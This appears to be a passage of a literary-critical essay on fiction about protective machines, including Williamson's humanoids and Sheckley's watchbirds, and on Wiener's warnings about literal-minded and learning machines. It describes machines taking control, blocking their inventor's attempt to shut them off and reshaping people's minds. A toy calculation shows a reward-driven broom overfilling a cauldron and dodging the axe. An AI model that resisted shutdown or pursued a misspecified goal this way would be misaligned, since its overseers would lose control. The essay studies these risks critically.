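### Where Williamson said the story came from

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt people's imaginations. He said it grew out of a feeling that inventions made "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run. He had also begun and abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion was unhurt by gravity, extreme temperatures or radiation. That story made him think about how inferior people are to machines in many ways, and he noted the theme that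 a perfect machine "would prove to be perfectly destructive".

McCaffery suggested that the story also resembled a child's rebellion against a protective mother. Williamson agreed but said he had seen this only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother feared scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it too long. He grew up feeling frustrated by people he could not hate because he loved them.

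The bomb is better evidence than the childhood story of what Williamson had in mind in 1947. He can hardly have remembered the crib himself, and by the time of the interview he had undergone two years of psychoanalysis and called himself a Freudian. But the childhood story explains why the machines are kind and why Underhill's own family welcomes them, which the bomb does not.

### Stoddard's comparison with Asimov

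Stoddard finds it striking that Asimov and Williamson gave their machines nearly the same rules and reached opposite verdicts. "Guard men from harm" corresponds to the First Law and "obey" to the Second. The Prime Directive says nothing about self-preservation, but Stoddard reasons that a humanoid must preserve itself in order to serve or guard anybody. (Sledge's account makes this inference unnecessary, since he designed Central to defend itself.)

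Stoddard attributes the opposite verdicts to politics. Government's role in daily life grew during the first half of the twentieth century. Liberals saw public agencies as obedient servants of the voters, while conservatives thought regulators were using the public welfare as an excuse to destroy competitive markets. In Stoddard's reading, Asimov's Machines finally make a planned economy work, and the executives who resist them are parasites. He compares the humanoids' takeover of every business, in exchange for lifelong care, to the socialist programme of expropriating the owners.

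That comparison fits the humanoids' rule better than the way they gain it. They arrive as a company that advertises, offers free trials and ruins its competitors by giving away a better product, so a reader could equally see them as a monopoly. Williamson gave Stoddard's reading some support. When McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could represent any protective structure that becomes restrictive, and mentioned government intervention, Williamson answered "Exactly." But he also told McCaffery that total freedom can be as destructive as total control.

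The rules alone don't explain why Asimov and Williamson reach opposite verdicts on protective machines. Like the humanoids' directive, Asimov's First Law outranks human orders and sets no minimum level of risk before a robot must act, so he could have made his robots ban driving. Instead, he usually had them respond to immediate danger. When his Machines take control of the economy, Susan Calvin explains and defends them. Williamson tells his story through a man whose shop the humanoids demolish.

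Stoddard's later essay *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* presents "With Folded Hands" as a comment on Asimov's robots. This is plausible because *Astounding* had printed the Three Laws five years earlier under the same editor, John W. Campbell. But Williamson traced the idea to his abandoned astronaut story and said he wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell.

### The sequel and its disputed ending

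Campbell had much more influence on the sequel. According to Monsen (2007), Campbell urged Williamson to turn the story into a novel. He also pointed Williamson to Joseph Rhine's research on psychic powers at Duke University and suggested that people might use such powers against the machines. *Astounding* serialised the novel in 1948 as ". . . And Searching Mind", and Simon and Schuster published it as *The Humanoids* in 1949. The writer Frederik Pohl later reported that Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, considered the novel the best nontechnical description yet written of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate.

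The hero, Clay Forester, runs a secret weapons project on another planet. The humanoids stop his research and give his unhappy wife a drug that reduces her to the mental state of a child. He joins rebels with psychic powers who plan to reach Central and amend the Prime Directive. Under their amendment, the humanoids could serve or defend a man only "at his own command" and could not restrain anyone against his will.

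The amendment puts "obey" above "guard". Underhill could have his doorknobs back, but he would not regain his customers. Read strictly, the amendment would also prevent a humanoid from holding back a murderer or rescuing an unconscious man who had not asked for help. Sledge built the humanoids to end war, but under the rebels' version they could not restrain the people who started one.

The rebels fail. Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician who accepts the humanoids and is allowed to stay free, helps them build a new brain that can use psychic forces. The humanoids then alter Forester's mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no desire to resist.

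Readers disagree about whether this ending is meant to be happy. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* calls the original story's ending chilling and the novel more hopeful. Monsen finds the novel's ending depressing and ambiguous. Stoddard leaves open whether Williamson sincerely endorsed the humanoids or intended a grim irony like that of Orwell's *1984*. Williamson told McCaffery that he had planned a tragedy, seen through the eyes of people "brainwashed into thinking they were happy". He admitted that it had not worked, and said that no two of the reviewers in about fifty newspapers read the ending the same way.

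The plot mostly fits his intention. Forester approves of the humanoids only after they have altered his mind, so his approval is no better evidence than the approval of the stranger who tried to shoot Sledge. Ironsmith is harder to dismiss because he accepts the humanoids from the beginning. Their inventor, whom the novel renames Mansfield, also defends them to Forester. A reader who trusts these two men has some reason to take the ending as sincere.

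### Are the humanoids literal-minded?

The humanoids carry out their directive completely, without changing its meaning. Sledge says that he tried to build a perfect machine and was "altogether too successful". The watchbirds keep changing what counts as murder, and homicide rises while they guard cars and spiders. Engineers could have improved the watchbirds by defining "living organism" and making them deal with human killers first. But making the humanoids more accurate or efficient would only tighten their control.

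Whether the humanoids succeed, however, depends on what counts as harm. Sledge thinks the futility he found is worse than war or death. If futility is a harm, the humanoids have failed to guard people from it. They notice the unhappiness it causes, but they treat it by altering the person, and once he reports that he is happy, they consider the harm removed. Nobody settled what "harm" meant for the humanoids, just as nobody defined "living organism" for the watchbirds.

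The humanoids understand people well and are much less literal-minded than Underhill's old androids. They know how to please Aurora, and they reassure the bank with a deposit before they ruin Underhill. They also know that he wants doorknobs, because he tells them, but they overrule him.

A literal reading of the Prime Directive would not produce the humanoids' behaviour, because the directive also requires them to obey. Its wording does not rank obedience against protection, so a machine that followed only the words would face a contradiction whenever somebody gave it a risky order.

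The term does fit in one respect, because the humanoids allow none of the exceptions that a person asked to guard a friend would assume, such as driving, football and sad novels. But explaining the exceptions to them would not help. Sledge knows which freedoms he wants to restore, but the humanoids will not let him reach the relays. In "Watchbird", by contrast, Gelsen doubts that anyone could specify all the exceptions the machines need.

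## Wiener's warnings and the sorcerer's apprentice

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) called both magic and machines "literal-minded". He thought people who build powerful machines should take old tales about wishes seriously, because the characters in them often get exactly what they ask for and regret it.

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. He later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its central ideas is feedback, in which a system compares its results with its goal and corrects itself. After the war he refused further military work. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) notes that he warned about artificial intelligence before anyone had coined the term. SF Encyclopedia's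 *Wiener, Norbert* lists two science fiction stories he wrote as W. Norbert, including "The Miracle of the Broom Closet" (1952).

### Four texts and their tales

Wiener (1949) put the argument briefly in *The Machine Age*, an essay for a newspaper that never printed it. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the Sunday editor of the *New York Times* commissioned the essay and disliked the first draft, so Wiener rewrote it. The newspaper then asked for the first draft again to combine the two, but Wiener was travelling in Mexico and gave up. A scholar found the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012, and Markoff published excerpts in May 2013.

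Wiener wrote in the essay that machines will do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". His example was "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs about a dried paw that grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where his son works comes to report that the son has died in an accident, and offers the parents £200. They wish their son back, hear a knocking in the night, and use the last wish to send the ghost away. Wiener added that independence in a learning machine brings "possible defiance of our wishes", and that the genie will not willingly go back into its bottle.

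Wiener (1950) developed the argument for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and a revised edition followed in 1954. In the 1954 text he again uses "The Monkey's Paw", along with the tales of a fisherman who asks for too many favours on his wife's behalf and another who releases a "djinnee" from a bottle. He does not mention the sorcerer's apprentice in his pages on these tales.

It is uncertain how much of this was already in the 1950 edition. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint, found the two editions significantly different but several chapters essentially unchanged. Newmedia (2006), in *cybernetics and the Internet*, calls them practically different books. *Computational Beauty* (2014) dates the central passage on learning machines and responsibility to 1950, but that could be the book's original publication date. The chapter refers to "the first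 edition" and to developments of the 1950s, so Wiener revised at least part of it.

The 1950 edition could have influenced "Watchbird", which Sheckley published in 1953. He could not yet have read the 1949 essay in print or anything that Wiener added in 1954.

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, 1960), Wiener refers to the sorcerer's apprentice and argues that people may be too slow to control their machines. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he retells the apprentice's story at more length, along with the fisherman's and "The Monkey's Paw". The golem of the title is a clay figure that, in legend, a rabbi in Prague brought to life.

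### Literal machines, learning machines and responsibility

Wiener's argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* starts with chess. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess machine might lead to a machine for judging military situations. A simple chess machine could examine every possibility two moves ahead and choose the best resulting position. A better one would also learn from past games.

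Wiener then asks what such a machine should be unable to learn. He calls behaviour that the designer fixes permanently a "constraint", and a tendency that leaves other behaviour possible a "preference". If the rules of chess are constraints, a learning machine can improve its tactics and will still play chess; otherwise, it may change "without notice" into a machine that does something else.

By this test, the watchbirds' makers fixed too little. They fixed the wording of the directive but let the birds work out what counted as a living organism. The birds treated even the built-in order to return for repair as a preference, and dropped it once they classed themselves as alive. To apply Wiener's remedy, the makers would also have had to fix the meaning of "murder", which Gelsen doubted anyone could do.

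Wiener writes that Americans have plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He describes an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about its mechanism but not its music. Macintyre has the same weakness, since he can explain the learning circuits in detail but has no answer to Gelsen's doubts about their purpose.

Wiener compares a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw of the tale, because it will be "completely literal-minded". He says people should not let it decide their conduct unless they have examined how it acts and know that they can accept its principles. He compares a machine that learns to the djinnee, because it is not obliged to decide as people would have, or in a way they would accept. Wiener warns that anyone who tries to pass his responsibility to either kind of machine will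 "cast his responsibility to the winds" and find it coming back on the whirlwind.

The watchbirds have both faults, since they apply the directive literally to a surgeon and extend it to a car. The examination Wiener recommends would have exposed the problem with surgeons before the launch, but the problem with cars would have been harder to find because the birds had not yet formed the definition that led to it.

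Wiener also counts armies, government bureaus and corporations as machines, built from "flesh and blood". The watchbird project fits this description, because the government and seven firms share the work and nobody is clearly in charge. At the end Gelsen blames himself, and so accepts the responsibility that Wiener says nobody can hand to a machine. He also blames everyone, which is less helpful, because the people who insisted on the learning circuits had more control than the rest.

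In *God and Golem*, Wiener suspects that some people want machines so that they can avoid blame. He compares this with castaways drawing lots to choose whom to eat, and with giving a firing squad some blank cartridges. He admits that the motive is hard to prove in any given case. It is also hard to prove in "Watchbird", where the manufacturers seem to want profit and fewer murders more than a way to avoid blame.

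Sheckley's story fits another of Wiener's fears less well. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) and imagined a machine that could govern a state. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that such a machine was far too crude to take over by itself. The danger was that a few people would use it to control everyone else. Nobody uses the watchbirds this way, and their sponsors lose control along with the rest of the country.

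### How a learning machine can be literal-minded

In the 1954 text, Wiener reserves the word "literal-minded" for machines that cannot learn. Ten years later, he expects learning machines to be literal-minded too. His definition of learning in *God and Golem* mostly resolves this apparent contradiction. He writes that a system learns if it adjusts its way of working to do better by some criterion. The machine may therefore find unexpected methods while the criterion stays exactly as the programmer wrote it.

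Wiener's example is a war game. A machine that plays to win will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. Wiener thought that the United States and the Soviet Union might be considering using learning machines to decide when to launch their atomic weapons.

The watchbirds are a harder case, because learning changes their criterion as well as their methods. A machine that plays a war game ruthlessly still uses its programmers' definition of victory, whereas the watchbirds start by protecting human victims and end up protecting potatoes too. Wiener's earlier warning about a chess machine that stops playing chess fits them better.

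"The Fisherman and the Jinni" does not fit Wiener's claim that all his tales concern magic that grants what people ask for instead of what they intend. The jinni follows no instruction. After centuries in his jar he has decided to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman escapes only by tricking him into climbing back inside. Because the jinni acts from malice, the tale offers little guidance on machines that have none.

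### Control that comes too late

People may know how to stop a machine and still fail to do so in time. Hill, in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2015), considers speed the most basic reason Wiener gave for loss of control. Hill quotes Wiener's 1960 warning that "the very slowness of our human actions" may nullify control over machines. Wiener gave the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour, which covers 88 feet in a second. If the driver needs one second to react and a wall is 80 feet away, perfect brakes will not help.

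The watchbirds share a new definition instantly, but each bird comes in for repair only once a week. Even if an engineer had a correction ready on the first day, installing it in every bird would take a week.

*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) draws a related point from the 1960 article, that people become less able to understand what machines are doing as the machines become more capable. Gelsen and his colleagues have the same problem with the watchbirds.

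In *God and Golem*, Wiener explains why ordinary wishes seldom end so badly. People usually work towards a goal in stages, compare each stage with what they expected, and turn back if something is wrong. The risk of catastrophe rises when the whole process runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it finishes. Wiener says he would not want to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree.

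Wiener is sceptical of "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. They work against a danger the designer understands, such as a pump that might explode, but offer very little protection against one that nobody has recognised. Macintyre's proposed restricting circuit has the same limit.

### The apprentice, the axe and the master

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in 1797. In the poem, an apprentice alone in the house uses his master's spell to make an old broom fetch water for a bath. The broom fills the tub and every bowl, and the boy realises that he has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves get up and carry water. As the house floods, he calls for his master and laments that he cannot get rid of the spirits he has summoned. The sorcerer returns and orders the brooms back into the corner.

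Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) casts Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. He chops the broom into splinters, and each splinter grows into a new broom with its own buckets.

Wiener's version of the story in *God and Golem* leaves out the axe. He emphasises the laziness of the apprentice, which he calls the true mother of invention, and compares the apprentice with the boy who was supposed to work a valve on an early steam engine but tied it to a moving part, a shortcut that led to automatic valve gear. The apprentice had the same idea but, unlike the other boy, had no way to turn the machine off.

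The part of the poem where the apprentice splits the broom with an axe most resembles the end of "Watchbird", where the manufacturers send out the Hawks. In both, frightened people try to destroy what they set loose and end up with more to fear. The apprentice's remedy fails immediately, because two brooms flood the house twice as fast as one. The Hawks do bring down watchbirds, but unlike the brooms, which only fetch water, they have learning circuits and begin to choose other prey.

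Goethe's poem also has a master who can stop every broom with one command. The watchbirds' makers have no such command and no master to turn to for one. In Williamson's story, Sledge comes closest to the returning master, but the humanoids he invented prevent him from stopping them. Wiener thought the rescue in Goethe's poem was too convenient and preferred "The Monkey's Paw" because it follows the idea to its logical end.

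### The broom as a calculation

The apprentice never tells the broom when to stop. Adding "until it is full" to his order might not have been enough, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the broom is filling a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom cannot be completely certain that it is full, perhaps because its view is poor or the cauldron might leak. After several buckets, the chance that the cauldron is full is 0.99, so the broom's expected score is 0.99. One more bucket would raise both to 0.999. That gain of 0.009 is small but positive, so the broom fetches the bucket. The next one might raise the chance to 0.9999 and add another 0.0009. As long as some doubt remains, another bucket improves the expected score, and water on the floor does not reduce it.

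Now suppose that each bucket lowers the broom's score by 0.01. The extra bucket changes the expected score by 0.009 − 0.01 = −0.001, so the broom stops. An earlier bucket that raised the chance from 0.9 to 0.99 would still have been worth fetching, because the gain of 0.09 exceeds the 0.01 deduction.

This remedy depends on getting the numbers right. If the apprentice is impatient and makes a full cauldron worth 100 instead of 1, the extra bucket is worth 0.9, which now outweighs the penalty of 0.01. The broom would fetch that bucket and one more before stopping.

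By the same calculation, the broom has a reason to avoid the axe. If fetching water carries no penalty and the apprentice destroys the broom when the chance is 0.99, the broom loses the 0.009 that another bucket would have added. It would do better by dodging, even though nobody told it to protect itself. The watchbirds also come to protect themselves, but for a different reason.

A penalty for each shock would not have saved the people in "Watchbird", however, because the birds protect a fly as fully as a person. If preventing any "murder" is worth 1, the birds guard both when the penalty is 0.5 per shock and neither when it is 2. The makers would have had to give people and flies different values, but the directive did not distinguish them.

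### Objections from Samuel and Pinker

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that improved by playing, answered Wiener in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from malfunctions, produces nothing that people have not put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

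Samuel's argument works against the djinnee and Wiener's talk of machines that might defy people, but not against the monkey's paw, which has no will either and still kills the son. The watchbirds' behavior follows from what people put into them, but their makers did not foresee it. Samuel's own program shows how this can happen, since a programmer can write the rules for learning without knowing what the program will learn from its games. If the machine's intentions are really the programmer's, as Samuel says, then the programmer is also responsible for what it does, and Samuel and Wiener agree on that.

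The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that tales of this kind describe a disaster in detail without showing how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the tales as forecasts, because a storyteller chooses the wish that goes wrong. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which ends with Wiener's comparison of magic and machines, cites one such tale. In a 1965 story, Arthur C. Clarke warned that the world's computers would take command of society once telephone lines connected them all. People now use connected computers every day, and that has not happened. The paper adds that this record may not be a safe guide to a machine far more intelligent than people.

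Wiener could reply that some dangers have no track record from which to calculate frequencies. He wrote in *God and Golem* that no one had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts in it, and the people who guessed at the least damage could present themselves as patriots. But a lack of statistics does not make a tale evidence that disaster is likely. The tales are more useful for showing how an instruction can go wrong, and Wiener's point about feedback suggests that this matters most in machines whose results become clear only when it is too late to turn back. At first, the watchbirds' results became clear while there was still time to turn back. Gelsen heard about the slaughterhouse worker while the birds were still coming in every week, and he responded by telling the meat packers to buy machines.
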